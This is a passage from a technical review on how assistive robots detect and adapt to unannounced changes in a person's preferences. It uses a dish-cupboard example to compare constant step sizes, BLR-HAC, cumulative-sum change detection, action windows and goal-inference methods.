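Methods for estimating a fixed quantity often reduce the step over time. If the step for the nth dish is 1/n, the running average becomes the ordinary average of all dishes, and the noise in it fades towards zero. After a switch, this makes the estimate slow to change, just as a belief in a fixed preference does. A robot that watched 200 dishes before the switch needs 1,800 more to remove 90 per cent of the error. With a constant step of 0.1, it needs 22, regardless of how many it watched before.

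Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, analyzed how an estimate updated with a constant step size behaves when the reward jumps. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, includes the result in a longer treatment. In this setting, an observer watches other learning algorithms improve their behaviour and tries to reconstruct the reward they are pursuing. Krishnamurthy's main motivation is an adversary's radar that adapts to what it detects. At each step, the observer moves its estimate along the gradient it has just seen, giving less weight to gradients from distant points, and adds a little random noise. The estimate visits high-reward points more often, so the observer can use a record of those visits to reconstruct the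 reward.

The tracking analysis assumes that the reward follows a Markov chain, jumping at random between a finite number of possibilities, as the preference does in the hidden Markov model. But the observer knows nothing about this chain, which appears only in the proof. The outcome depends on how large the step size is relative to the rate of jumps.

If the update step is much larger than the rate at which the reward changes, the observer learns almost as though the reward were fixed. If the step is much smaller, the observer learns an average of all the rewards, weighted by the share of time each applies. If the two are similar, the estimate keeps moving toward the current reward and changes direction whenever the reward jumps.

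The running average at the cupboard behaves the same way. For someone who switches every 200 dishes, the rate of change is 0.005 per dish. A step of 0.1 is 20 times that, and the estimate settles soon after each switch. With a step of 0.005, the average estimate swings between 0.36 and 0.64, and the robot uses the wrong shelf for about 75 of every 200 dishes. With a step of 0.001, the estimate stays between about 0.47 and 0.53, so the robot would conclude that the person doesn't mind where the dishes go, although they have had a clear preference throughout. A step of 1/n eventually leads to the same result, because it shrinks below any fixed rate of change.

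Krishnamurthy and Yin's result is useful for unannounced changes in preference because it covers jumps, whereas classical tracking analysis assumed that the target moves continuously. But it describes behaviour in the limit of very small steps and does not give the delay after any particular jump. It also assumes that the observer sees noisy gradients, which contain more information than a robot gets from seeing a bowl on a shelf. The result supports choosing a constant step size but doesn't determine which step size would suit a particular person.

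A robot can also forget by discarding old data. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a service robot that learns which tasks a person wants help with. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, rates the physical and mental demands of the tasks people do themselves and those they ask the robot to do. A small classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. Before each new request, the robot retrains the classifier on data from only the last few days, so that it can adapt if, for example, the person's physical condition changes.

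At the cupboard, averaging the last 19 dishes would give the same noise as a running average with a step of 0.1. After the person's preference changes, the window takes ten dishes to remove half the error and the running average takes seven, but the window removes all the error after 19. If the window is measured in days and the person is away for longer than it lasts, the robot has no data when they return.

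### Starting from a good guess

Small updates take little computation, but a robot that starts without knowing what the person wants needs many of them. The person would have to correct it on most objects before it became useful. Large neural networks trained on many people's preferences make better first guesses, but retraining them during a task is slow and may keep the person waiting. Newman and colleagues combine the two approaches in BLR-HAC (Bootstrapped Logistic Regression for Human Agent Collaboration). A large network supplies the starting weights for a small linear model, which the robot updates after each correction.

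They test it on a simulated task of putting things away. The person picks up an object, the robot chooses a location for it, and the person corrects the placement if it is wrong. Each location holds one object, and an episode ends when all the locations are full. The three versions of the task have 5, 10 and 25 objects and as many locations as objects. A preference is a table of weights with a row for each object and a column for each location. To place a bowl, the robot picks the location with the highest weight in the bowl's row.

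Newman and colleagues generated 1,000 training preferences in four clusters and recorded how people with those preferences would arrange the objects. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on these records. The transformer takes the recent history of placements and corrections, up to 50 steps, and outputs a complete table of weights. Training adjusts the network until the table leads to the right placements.

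For new simulated people, and before any weight updates, the transformer placed 77 per cent of objects correctly in the smallest task, 67 per cent in the middle one and 41 per cent in the largest. A linear model trained to produce the same kind of table placed 67, 52 and 29 per cent correctly. When the transformer predicted placements directly instead of producing the table, its accuracy in the largest task fell to 16 per cent.

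### The update rule

After the person's correction, BLR-HAC changes the table by

new θ = old θ − α × (robot's placement − corrected placement),

where α is the step size and each placement is a table of zeros with a single 1, in the row of the object and the column of the location. The rule therefore subtracts α from the weight of the location the robot chose and adds α to the weight of the location the person chose. If the robot was right, the two placements are the same, they cancel, and nothing changes.

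Suppose the transformer's starting table gives a bowl a weight 6 points higher on the high shelf than on the low one, and the person now wants it low. With a step size of 1, each correction lowers the high shelf's weight by 1 and raises the low shelf's by 1, so the gap shrinks by 2. After three corrections, the shelves are tied. If the robot sticks with the high shelf in a tie, a fourth correction puts the low shelf ahead by 2. If the person later changes back, two corrections will be enough because the large starting gap is gone.

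Unlike this rule, full logistic regression would subtract a probability-weighted average of all the placements the robot considered possible, so a correct placement would still strengthen the estimate slightly. Under BLR-HAC, correct placements don't change the estimate, so 200 in a row leave the gap where it was. This helps after a silent change, because a long history doesn't make the estimate harder to correct.

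The drawback is that nothing offsets the person's slips. Suppose someone still prefers the high shelf but puts one dish in five on the low one. Starting from a gap of 6, four slips reverse the estimate even if many correct placements come between them, and four slips take only 20 dishes on average. In the long run, upward and downward corrections have to balance, or the gap would grow without limit. The person moves 80 per cent of the robot's low placements up and 20 per cent of its high placements down, so the corrections balance only when the robot puts 80 per cent of the dishes on the high shelf. Always using the high shelf would match the preference every time. A smaller step would preserve the starting gap for longer but lead to the same 80 per cent.

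### The test of silent change

To test adaptation, Newman and colleagues ran 20 episodes for each simulated person and replaced that person's preference with a different random one after the tenth. The robot received no signal of the change. They compared BLR-HAC with a linear model that started from scratch and a transformer that continued training between episodes.

All three methods became less accurate after the change, but BLR-HAC's accuracy fell least in every version of the task. In the small and medium tasks, it then performed about as well as the transformer. With 25 objects, it was more accurate than the linear model but improved at the same rate, and the transformer recovered faster than both. Newman and colleagues describe these results as mixed support for their expectation that BLR-HAC would recover well.

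The drop may be smaller partly because BLR-HAC updates its weights sooner. The scores are averages over whole episodes, and BLR-HAC can adjust its weights after the first correction of the eleventh episode. The transformer's input includes recent corrections, but its weights do not change until the episode ends.

Newman and colleagues think the transformer recovers faster in the largest task because it makes better use of the extra data. The table's shape probably matters too. It has 625 weights, one for each combination of 25 objects and 25 locations, and each correction changes only two of them, both in the moved object's row. The robot therefore learns nothing about the salad bowl when the person moves a soup bowl. If the person has reorganised the whole cupboard, they have to correct the objects one by one, perhaps several times each. If they have changed their mind only about soup bowls,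 the robot is right to leave the other rows unchanged.

The robot can give weights to qualities such as colour or material instead of to individual objects, so that one correction applies to every similar object. *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024) compared the two approaches in simulation. Weights for individual objects worked better when a person's preferences for similar objects were unrelated. When those preferences were related, what the robot learned about qualities carried over to objects it had not seen. After an unannounced change in preference, weighting qualities should speed up recovery, but one mistaken correction would also affect more objects.

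BLR-HAC's main advantage is that its updates take little computation. Each update takes about two operations for every pair of object and location, or 1,250 in the largest task, while updating the transformer takes about 400 million. Even a small processor could update the table between two dishes without making the person wait.

A large model can sometimes adapt without any weight updates. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes an AI tutor that chooses between a direct and an interactive teaching style based on the conversation so far. The tutor trained only with students whose preferences were fixed. In the test, the student's preference switched at a random point between the second and seventh turns. Although the tutor's weights were frozen, satisfaction recovered at the first turn where it could respond to the new preference. A robot that sees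 only dish placements would probably need longer, because a student's reply usually reveals more than the position of one dish.

### What changes with real people

Newman and colleagues used simulated people in their experiments, who corrected every error at once and always to the location their preference called for. This makes large steps look better than they would in a home. The researchers tried step sizes of 1, 5 and 10 for the linear updates and used 10 throughout. With a step of 10, a single correction reverses a gap of 6, which is ideal if corrections are never mistaken. But if a person makes a mistake with one dish in five, the robot would put the bowl wherever it went last time, even if that was a mistake.

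Real people also let some errors pass. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements, and notes that people's decisions to step in do not always match the robot's success or failure. To learn from the timing, Wang assumed that a person's opinion of the robot's behaviour worsens as the intervention approaches, either steadily or after an early peak. Models trained on the movements before an intervention predicted well when people would step in, but comparing the corrected movement with the one it replaced was more useful for working out the person's goal. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, including for people whose data the models had not seen.

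If the person at the cupboard corrects only half the robot's mistakes, it takes eight misplaced bowls on average to get the four corrections needed to close a gap of 6. BLR-HAC's rule ignores the uncorrected mistakes. A robot that used full logistic regression and treated every uncorrected bowl as correct would count those mistakes as evidence for the old preference. If the person corrected fewer than half of the robot's mistakes and the steps were small, the robot could go on using the wrong shelf almost indefinitely. Ignoring uncorrected placements therefore helps when people tolerate the robot's mistakes but hurts when they make mistakes themselves, and a kitchen robot will have to deal with both.

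*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested fast adaptation with 12 people, who typed corrections to a robot that updated its reward after each one. The method, FLEX, uses a language model to change the features in that reward. If someone writes "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden this to all electronics, and drop a feature for a bowl that no longer matters. A typed correction avoids much of the ambiguity of a push because it states what is wrong. But the researchers assigned the participants their preferences and kept them fixed. The study therefore shows that a robot can adapt quickly when people explain their corrections, but it did not test preferences that change without explanation, as when someone silently moves a bowl.

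Studies in which robots learn continuously from corrections also use artificial people. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) has several scripted users who want different things from the same robot. For example, one wants it to go through the low gap in a wall, and another prefers the high gap. The scripts specify what makes each user intervene, such as the robot moving too fast or putting an object down too far from the preferred spot. Differences between users could also cause a problem in a shared kitchen. If two people with opposite preferences take turns at the cupboard and the robot keeps one estimate for both, every change of person looks like an unannounced change in preference.

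People's feelings about adaptation matter as well as its accuracy. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people had ten interactions with an assistant that offers unprompted help. They rated a version that adapted in real time above one that stayed the same on all five measures, including trust and comfort. They also valued stable learning that they could correct, and inconsistent adaptation may weaken trust even when each response is reasonable. This is a reason to update in smaller steps than accuracy alone would suggest, since a robot that changes shelves after every slip may seem unreliable even if it is soon right again.

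People's preferences may not usually change completely between two episodes either. The blind participants in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* moved gradually from trying out the guide robot's features to using them more deliberately. Some grew more confident over the weeks, while others stayed the same or became less confident in the third week. When change is gradual, a method with a constant step has more time to adjust its estimate.

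In his thesis, Newman raises the related concern that updates based on what people do in the moment probably favour immediate wants over broader values. For example, someone may sincerely want to stay safe on a motorcycle and still ride without a helmet. A person who wants the good glasses kept out of reach may leave them on the low shelf when tired, and BLR-HAC would learn that the person prefers the low shelf. Newman suggests supplementing these updates by interviewing people about what they want.

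As of late 2026, the evidence that BLR-HAC can track an unannounced preference change still comes from simulation. Newman's thesis proposes building a real table-setting robot that gets its starting weights from a modern foundation model, and studying whether people like its help. The more recent studies each test part of the problem, but none combines real people, a robot that updates after every correction, and a preference that changes without anyone saying so.

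## Detecting when the preference changed and deciding which past actions still count

A robot that learns with a constant step size can follow a change of preference without detecting it. Old dishes lose influence at a fixed rate, whether or not they are still informative. A robot that detects changes can instead use every dish placed since the last change and drop the older ones all at once. But it may detect a change that never happened and throw away good evidence.

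### A running total of surprises

The classic detector is the cumulative sum test. Suppose the person has preferred the high shelf so far. The robot keeps a total that starts at zero, adds one for each dish on the low shelf and subtracts one for each dish on the high shelf, but never lets the total fall below zero. When the total reaches a threshold, the robot concludes that the person now prefers the low shelf. It then resets the total to zero and reverses the scoring, adding one for each dish on the high shelf and subtracting one for each dish on the low shelf.

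The floor at zero keeps a long history from slowing detection, because a few dishes that don't fit the old preference are always enough to trigger an alarm.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the general version. Each observation adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the change to its probability before. A dish on the low shelf is four times as probable after the switch, so it adds log 4. A dish on the high shelf is a quarter as probable, so it subtracts log 4. Dividing these amounts by log 4 gives the steps of one.

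The averages are easy to derive. Take a threshold of 3 and a person who still prefers the high shelf. The total first has to go from 0 to 1, which takes one slip, or 5 dishes on average. From 1, the next dish takes the total to 2 with probability 0.2. Otherwise it drops back to 0 and has to make both steps again. If D is the average number of dishes needed to get from 1 to 2, then

D = 1 + 0.8 × (5 + D),

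which gives D = 25. The same reasoning gives 105 dishes for the step from 2 to 3. The average wait until a false alarm is therefore 5 + 25 + 105 = 135 dishes. After a real switch, the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 trade places, the three steps take 1.25, 1.56 and 1.64 dishes, and the average delay is 4.5.

| Threshold | Average delay after a real switch | Average wait until a false alarm | Dishes per 200 during which the robot is wrong |
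|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 dishes | 5 dishes | 41 |
| 2 | 2.8 dishes | 30 dishes | 20 |
| 3 | 4.5 dishes | 135 dishes | 11 |
| 4 | 6.1 dishes | 560 dishes | 8 |
| 5 | 7.8 dishes | 2,265 dishes | 8 |

The last column is an approximation for someone who switches once in 200 dishes, and it includes the time the robot takes to recover from false alarms. After a false alarm, the person's ordinary behaviour looks like a change back to the high shelf, so recovery takes about as long as detecting a real switch. For this person, thresholds of 4 and 5 are about equally good. A threshold of 3 would produce roughly three false alarms for every two real changes.

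With a threshold of 2, the test is the same as waiting for two surprising dishes in a row, because a single fitting dish returns the total to zero. At higher thresholds, the test does better than waiting for a run of surprising dishes. For example, a threshold of 6 has a delay of 9.4 dishes and a false alarm every 9,090 dishes, compared with 10.3 and 3,905 for waiting for five surprising dishes in a row.

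No other rule can improve on this tradeoff in the worst case. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden showed that the test is optimal in the limit where false alarms become very rare, and Moustakides then proved it exactly optimal by the same criterion, which is the average delay after whatever history makes detection slowest. In the cupboard example, that history leaves the total at zero when the preference changes. The delays in the table assume this, and the total is in fact at zero about three quarters of the time.

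Xie and colleagues also report that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. In the cupboard example, each fourfold increase in that time adds about 1.7 dishes to the delay. The robot can therefore make false alarms much rarer with fairly little extra delay, as long as it knows how the person behaves before and after the change.

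The robot often doesn't know how consistently the person uses the shelf they prefer. If the person still prefers the high shelf but uses it 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, a robot with an alarm threshold of 4 raises a false alarm every 41 dishes instead of every 560. If the person stops caring about shelves altogether, the robot raises an alarm about every 20 dishes and keeps switching between the shelves. This switching is mostly harmless, since the person doesn't mind where the dishes go. The optimality proofs also assume that each dish is independent evidence, so the robot has to count an armful of plates as one placement.

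### Finding the moment of the change

An alarm comes some dishes after the preference changes, so the robot also needs to estimate when the change happened to decide which dishes still count. The cumulative sum already provides this estimate, because the change most probably happened just after the total was last at zero.

Suppose the threshold is 3 and the person places ten dishes in the order high, high, low, high, high, low, low, high, low, low. The totals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, so the alarm comes at the tenth dish. The total was last at zero after the fifth dish, so the robot relearns from the last five, four of which went on the low shelf. It treats the third dish, placed low, as a slip under the old preference, and the eighth, placed high, as a slip under the new one.

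An estimate from so few dishes tends to be too extreme, because the robot detects a change only when the dishes happen to lean strongly one way. If the last three dishes had all gone on the low shelf, they would give the robot no sign that the person ever uses the high one. The robot should keep its earlier estimate of how often the person slips and relearn only which shelf the person prefers.

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to phone apps that send people health advice. Its test, which also uses cumulative sums, searches stored data for the most recent point at which the best course of action changed. The app then learns only from the data after that point. The best action can change because people get used to prompts, and a message that once got them walking starts to annoy them. In data on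 medical interns, learning only from the recent data led to advice that added about 100 steps per person per day on average in some specialties. The test can detect both gradual and abrupt changes, but it pools the records of many interns, and a household robot has only one or two people to learn from.

### Windows of recent actions

A simpler way to drop old evidence is to use only a fixed number of recent actions. Ménager, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Goal Recognition Using Windowed Action Sequences*, do this with an existing program that recognises goals. The program compares a person's actions with a library of plans and picks the goal of the most similar plan. If it uses the whole history, it can keep picking the old goal long after the person has dropped it. Limiting the input to the last five actions leaves little from the old goal to match.

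They tested this on simulated agents that changed goals partway through a task. In one task, an agent making sandwiches for children switched between ordinary and gluten-free ones. The program found the new goal in every run with the window and in 11 per cent of runs without it. In another, a planetary rover switched between collecting soil and collecting rock, and the program found the new goal in 92 per cent of runs with the window and 12 per cent without it.

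The rover test also shows that a program can find the right goal without correctly detecting when the goal changed. The two missions share every action except taking the sample, so the program identified the first goal correctly in only 14 per cent of runs with the window. When it later corrected this mistake, it recorded a change of goal. The changes it detected were on average 22 actions away from the real ones, with or without the window. At the cupboard, a robot that started with the wrong shelf could similarly mistake its own correction for a change in the person's preference. This would matter if the robot used the supposed change to estimate how often the person switches.

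The window length involves the same tradeoff as the threshold. The table shows a robot that follows the majority of the last few dishes.

| Window length | Low placements in a row needed to change shelf | Share of the time that slips alone give the wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dishes | 2 | 10% |
| 5 dishes | 3 | 6% |
| 9 dishes | 5 | 2% |
| 15 dishes | 8 | 0.4% |

A window should also be shorter than the usual time between changes, or it will nearly always mix old and new behaviour. In one of Ménager and colleagues' simulated patrols, a soldier's goal changed at the third, fourth and sixth actions, and even with a window of five the program sometimes reacted too slowly. They conclude that the best length depends on the scenario, and warn that a short window may make the program too quick to report a change.

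In *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams*, Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the person's preference from a short window of actions, then use each estimate to update a belief about the preference weights. If an update changes this belief sharply, the robot infers that the person's intent has changed. The researchers designed the method for both switches and drift, and report that in simulation it tracked changing preferences, identified changes of intent and let a robot teammate improve the team's performance.

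Comparing successive estimates detects sudden switches better than gradual drift. Suppose the robot compares each batch of ten dishes with the batch before. Even if the person's preference stays the same, the share of dishes on the high shelf varies by about 0.2 from one batch to the next. A switch between two batches changes the share by 0.6, which is large enough to notice. Drift from one shelf to the other over 200 dishes changes it by only 0.03 per batch, which is too small for any single comparison to reveal. A robot that keeps updating its belief will still follow the drift, but without detecting a change.

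### When the length of the window is itself uncertain

With Bayesian online change-point detection, a robot can avoid choosing a window by keeping a belief about how long ago the preference last changed. After each dish, the robot assigns a probability to every possible number of dishes since the last change. For each possibility, it estimates the preference using only the dishes since that change. If the latest dish was surprising, the probability moves towards more recent changes. Unlike with the cumulative sum at the cupboard, the robot doesn't need to know the new preference in advance, but it does need to assume a chance of change per step.

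*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods, including this one. Two simulated robot arms shared a small work area. One picked up and moved objects, while the other acted as a helper, a competitor for the object, an obstacle or a passive bystander, and switched roles once per episode without any signal. Robots that tried to detect the switch had 1.1 collisions per episode after it, compared with 2.3 for a robot that never adapted.

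Naik and colleagues report that detection rates depended on how much timing error they allowed. With a tolerance of five steps, or a quarter of a second, every method detected every change. With a tolerance of three steps, the rates ranged from 30 to 86 per cent, and the change-point method detected 58 per cent of changes. The best method without inside information was their own network, at 86 per cent. It combines a running belief, recent observations and its error in predicting the other arm's last movement.

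The five-step result seems inconsistent with another of their figures, since a quarter of one method's detections took six steps or more. The gap at three steps also made little difference to safety. All the detectors, including those that were usually late, had between 1.0 and 1.3 collisions per episode. In longer episodes, a robot using the new network spent slightly less time dangerously close to the other arm than a robot that was told the exact moment of the change, which Naik and colleagues attribute to the network revising its belief more smoothly. For a robot that moves bowls, a delay of 50 milliseconds would matter even less, but detecting the change one dish late means the person has to move one more bowl.

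### Preferring the history with the fewest changes

Any sequence of placements has many possible explanations. If a person places seven dishes high and three low, with each low placement between two high ones, the robot could infer that the person made three mistakes, or that they changed their mind six times and made none. The second explanation fits every placement but is almost certainly wrong.

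Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, make the preference for simple histories exact by looking for a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour and changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. It extends each stretch for as long as a single fixed reward can explain it, then marks a switch and begins a new stretch. It goes backwards because people who plan ahead choose their present action partly for what comes later, so the later rewards must be known before the earlier ones can be worked out. Shehab and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds the smallest possible number of switches.

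The algorithm was tested on a simulated agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps while its reward switched five times. When the algorithm had the exact probability of every action, it found all five switches. When it had to estimate these probabilities from recorded runs, it needed eight million runs to do as well. With a million runs it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. It never found more switches than there were. With little data, the range of plausible probabilities is so wide that one fixed reward can explain nearly all of the agent's behavior, so the algorithm detects fewer switches.

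The reward also switched at the same moments in every run. A person's change of mind happens once and can't be repeated to collect more examples, so the algorithm is of little direct use to a household robot. A robot that shares the algorithm's bias toward the fewest switches will tend to miss changes when data are scarce and so keep an outdated preference.

The robot can weigh switches against slips instead of assuming as few switches as possible, however many slips that implies. If the person switches once in 200 dishes, a switch just before a given dish is about 200 times less probable than no switch. Four low dishes in a row after a long run of high ones are enough to outweigh this, because each favours a switch by a factor of 4, which multiplies to 4^4, or 256.

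If the next ten dishes go high again, however, the robot can explain the four low dishes as a change of mind only by assuming two switches, one in each direction. Two switches are about 40,000 times less probable than none, which far outweighs the factor of 256, so the most probable history is that the person slipped four times in a row. It would take at least eight low dishes in a row to make two changes of mind more probable.

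A robot can therefore be right to change shelves after the fourth low dish and later correctly decide that the preference never changed. This is a reason to set old observations aside after an alarm rather than delete them. If the alarm turns out to be false, the robot can bring them back instead of learning the old preference again.

### Keeping the actions that still fit

The methods described so far choose a point in time and discard every action before it. Some of those actions may still be relevant after the change, as when the cook switches from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. Ghose and colleagues' method instead sorts past actions by whether they fit the new goal.

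The robot has a list of goals, here recipes, and a bank of policies, which are the different orders in which someone could carry out each recipe. As the person works, the robot keeps several candidate subsets of their past actions (three in the experiments) and checks each against the bank to see whether it could be part of some recipe. It uses subsets because the full history may contain a mistake or steps from a recipe the person has abandoned. If no candidate fits any recipe, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes.

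The robot then reconsiders which past actions are relevant. It keeps general actions, such as fetching fruit, as evidence because they serve many recipes. It discards actions that make sense only for the old recipe, such as switching on the blender, and uses the remaining history to start on the new goal.

The actions in most recipes can be done in many orders, so the bank is too large to search exactly. Ghose and colleagues instead trained a classifier on 300,000 example sequences, 10,000 for each of 30 recipes. It estimates the probability of each recipe from a record of which actions have occurred. On sequences it had not seen, it picked the right recipe 87 per cent of the time. The record leaves out the order of the actions, so the robot relies on the choice of subset to separate old actions from new ones.

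The robot also uses its own actions to learn about the person's goal. Before each step, it builds a tree of what it could do, how the person might respond and what could follow. It considers the five most likely actions at each point and looks three actions ahead, which gives up to 125 possible futures for each of the three candidate subsets. It scores each future on how much it helps with the probable goals and whether it leads the person to a differentiating action, one that belongs to some of these goals but not others. It takes the first step of the highest-scoring future, watches what the person does and plans again. Differentiating actions reveal the most when the robot's help leaves the person a real choice. For example, if the robot fetches both yogurt and a glass, the person may put the yogurt in the blender, which suggests a smoothie, or in the glass, which suggests a parfait.

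### How well it worked

In simulation, an artificial cook started one of the 30 recipes and could change to any of the other 29, which gives 870 pairs. Ghose and colleagues ran each pair three times with three kinds of cook. The first never changed goals. The second changed once and made no mistakes. The third changed once and had a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at each step. The cook and the robot took turns, and sessions without mistakes averaged 28.7 steps.

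Ghose and colleagues compared their method with three others. One was Jain and Argall's recursive Bayesian method, which allows for goal changes. The other two choose informative robot actions but assume a fixed goal. Ghose and colleagues treated these two mainly as reference points because both often failed to detect changes at all.

When the cook never changed goals, both the new method and Jain and Argall's made their last wrong guess around the middle of the session, earlier than the other two. This condition tests for false alarms, and the new method's additions gave it no clear advantage over Jain and Argall's older belief update. When the cook changed goals, with or without mistakes, the new method recognised the new recipe sooner, made its last wrong guess earlier and was right for a larger share of the session than any of the others. It also added few unnecessary steps, whereas a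 robot that did everything wrong could double the length of the session.

How soon a robot detects a change depends on how detection is measured. Ghose and colleagues counted the steps from a switch to the first correct guess, but point out that a robot can guess correctly by luck while it is still uncertain. Counting the steps to the last wrong guess is stricter, because every guess after that is correct. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for a cupboard robot with only two shelves, since it can be right by chance half the time.

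The new method both keeps a longer history than Jain and Argall's and acts to make the person's goal visible, so the results don't show what caused the improvement. Ghose and colleagues argue that a method that only watches may have to wait a long time for a revealing action. If acting to reveal the goal accounts for most of the improvement, adding informative actions to an ordinary belief update might work nearly as well as tracking subsets of the history.

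In a small trial comparing the new method with Jain and Argall's on a physical robot, one of the researchers acted as the cook. Both times, the researcher started a berry smoothie with the same actions and switched to a fruit parfait at the same point. With the new method, the robot fetched yogurt and a glass after the berries were out and the blender was on. When the researcher put the yogurt in the glass, the robot quickly recognised the change, then fetched oatmeal and added fruit. With Jain and Argall's method, it identified the smoothie correctly but struggled to recognise the parfait until the last step. The trial shows that the new method can run on a real robot, but it doesn't show how often the method would succeed with other people, because it tested only one planned switch by someone who knew how the system worked.

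### Hidden switches and misleading mistakes

A robot can't detect a switch between overlapping recipes until the person does something that fits only one of them. If the cook decides on a parfait while still fetching berries, which both recipes use, the robot sees no change. The rover missions had the same problem. Naik and colleagues found that the change from helper to competitor was the hardest to detect, because both approach the object in a similar way.

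A change of goal that the robot can't see often does little harm, because the robot's help is useful for both the old goal and the new one. It becomes a problem when the robot works ahead of the person. If the robot blends the berries while the cook is silently planning a parfait, its work no longer serves both goals and can't be undone. While two likely goals still share some steps, the robot should do those first and leave irreversible steps until the person has shown which goal they want.

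Mistakes cause the opposite problem. A cook who absent-mindedly pours yogurt into a glass while making a smoothie does the same thing as a cook who has switched to a parfait. The robot can leave that action out of a candidate subset and keep inferring that the goal is a smoothie, but it can also dismiss the first sign of a real switch this way. Only later actions can show which happened, so a robot that tolerates mistakes has to accept some delay in detecting switches, as it does at the cupboard. In the simulation, a cook who took about 14 of the 28.7 steps and erred on a tenth of those would make about 1.4 mistakes per session, compared with at most one switch. An unexpected action was therefore at least as likely to be a mistake as the first sign of a new goal.

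Checking whether actions fit a goal also works much better for recipes than for preferences. A single action can rule out a recipe that doesn't include it. No placement at the cupboard can rule out a preference, because someone who prefers the high shelf still puts one dish in five on the low one. Every history of placements fits both preferences to some degree, so the robot has to go back to counting placements.

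The idea of keeping what still fits does carry over. Suppose a person who prefers the high shelf and likes to keep glasses together switches to the low shelf but still groups the glasses. Their old placements are then outdated evidence about height but still valid evidence about grouping. A robot could keep a separate cumulative sum for each feature and, when one raises an alarm, discard only the evidence about that feature. This should speed up relearning when people change one thing at a time. With many features, however, false alarms become more frequent. Ten independent sums that each raise a false alarm every 560 dishes would together raise one about every 56 dishes.

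Ghose and colleagues' method also depends on assumptions that a kitchen may not meet. The robot must know every possible goal and the ways to reach it, and it must see the whole state of the kitchen. The cook and the robot must take turns without waiting, and neither may repeat an action, which would exclude a person who moves the same bowl back every evening. In the experiments, the cook did not announce the change of goal but said each action aloud so that the robot could match it to its list. Choosing each robot action took two to five seconds on a powerful graphics card, which is tolerable when cooking in turns but slow for handing someone plates.

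The same group has since relaxed the first of these assumptions. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that works without a fixed list of goals. When the cook's actions fit several dishes, the robot asks a question, such as whether the cook wants red or white sauce.

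## When behaviour changes but the preference does not

The methods described so far detect lasting changes in behaviour and treat them as changes of preference. But people can also start using the low shelf for reasons unrelated to a new preference. A robot that then updates its model of their preferences misattributes the change. This error is harder to avoid than a false alarm caused by a few slips, because waiting for more evidence often doesn't help.

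### Other reasons for using the low shelf

In each of these cases, dishes start going on the low shelf although the person's preference is the same as before.

| Cause | Example | What would distinguish it from a new preference |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The person is on the phone and puts a bowl down without looking | The next dishes go high |
| Fatigue or injury | A sore shoulder makes it painful to lift heavy plates | Light cups still go high |
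| Learning the task | Someone new to the kitchen tries both shelves to see which works better | The placements settle as they gain experience |
| A changed belief about the world | The person thinks a bracket on the high shelf is loose | They return to the high shelf once they find that it is firm |
| A temporary circumstance | Guests are staying and need to reach the plates | The plates go high again when the guests leave |
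| A second person in the kitchen | A flatmate who prefers the low shelf puts the dishes away on Thursdays | Dishes go low only on Thursdays |
| A concern the robot has no feature for | Steam from a new kettle reaches one end of the high shelf | Dishes still go high at the other end |

The robot's own conduct can also be the cause, for example if it parks in front of the cupboard and blocks the high shelf.

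How the robot should help depends on why the behaviour changed. If the person now prefers the low shelf, the robot should put plates there. If they have a sore shoulder, the robot should lift the plates to the high shelf for them. If they are using the low shelf only while guests are staying, the robot should use it too but remember the old preference. A robot that only copies people can ignore these differences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about imitation in general: the inferred preference needn't be the true one as long as it helps the robot reproduce the behaviour. But a robot that copies someone with a sore shoulder will put the plates on the low shelf, even though it could put them on the high shelf the person still prefers.

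A person's mistaken beliefs can be especially misleading about what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work. Someone who wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work could have behaved the same way. An observer who assumes noisily rational choice cannot tell the two apart.

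### Why more plates do not help

Suppose the person starts putting heavy plates on the low shelf. The robot considers three explanations: nothing has changed and these are slips, the person now prefers the low shelf, or the person still prefers the high shelf but has a sore shoulder. Before seeing any plates, it assigns "no change" 20 times the probability of a new preference, and a sore shoulder five times the probability of a new preference.

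A person with the new preference puts each heavy plate on the low shelf with probability 0.8. Suppose that a person with a sore shoulder would do the same. Each plate on the low shelf then multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and each plate on the high shelf multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. The odds therefore stay at 5 to 1 in favour of the shoulder, however many plates the robot sees. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* states the general principle that if two theories make the same predictions, their relative probability never changes.

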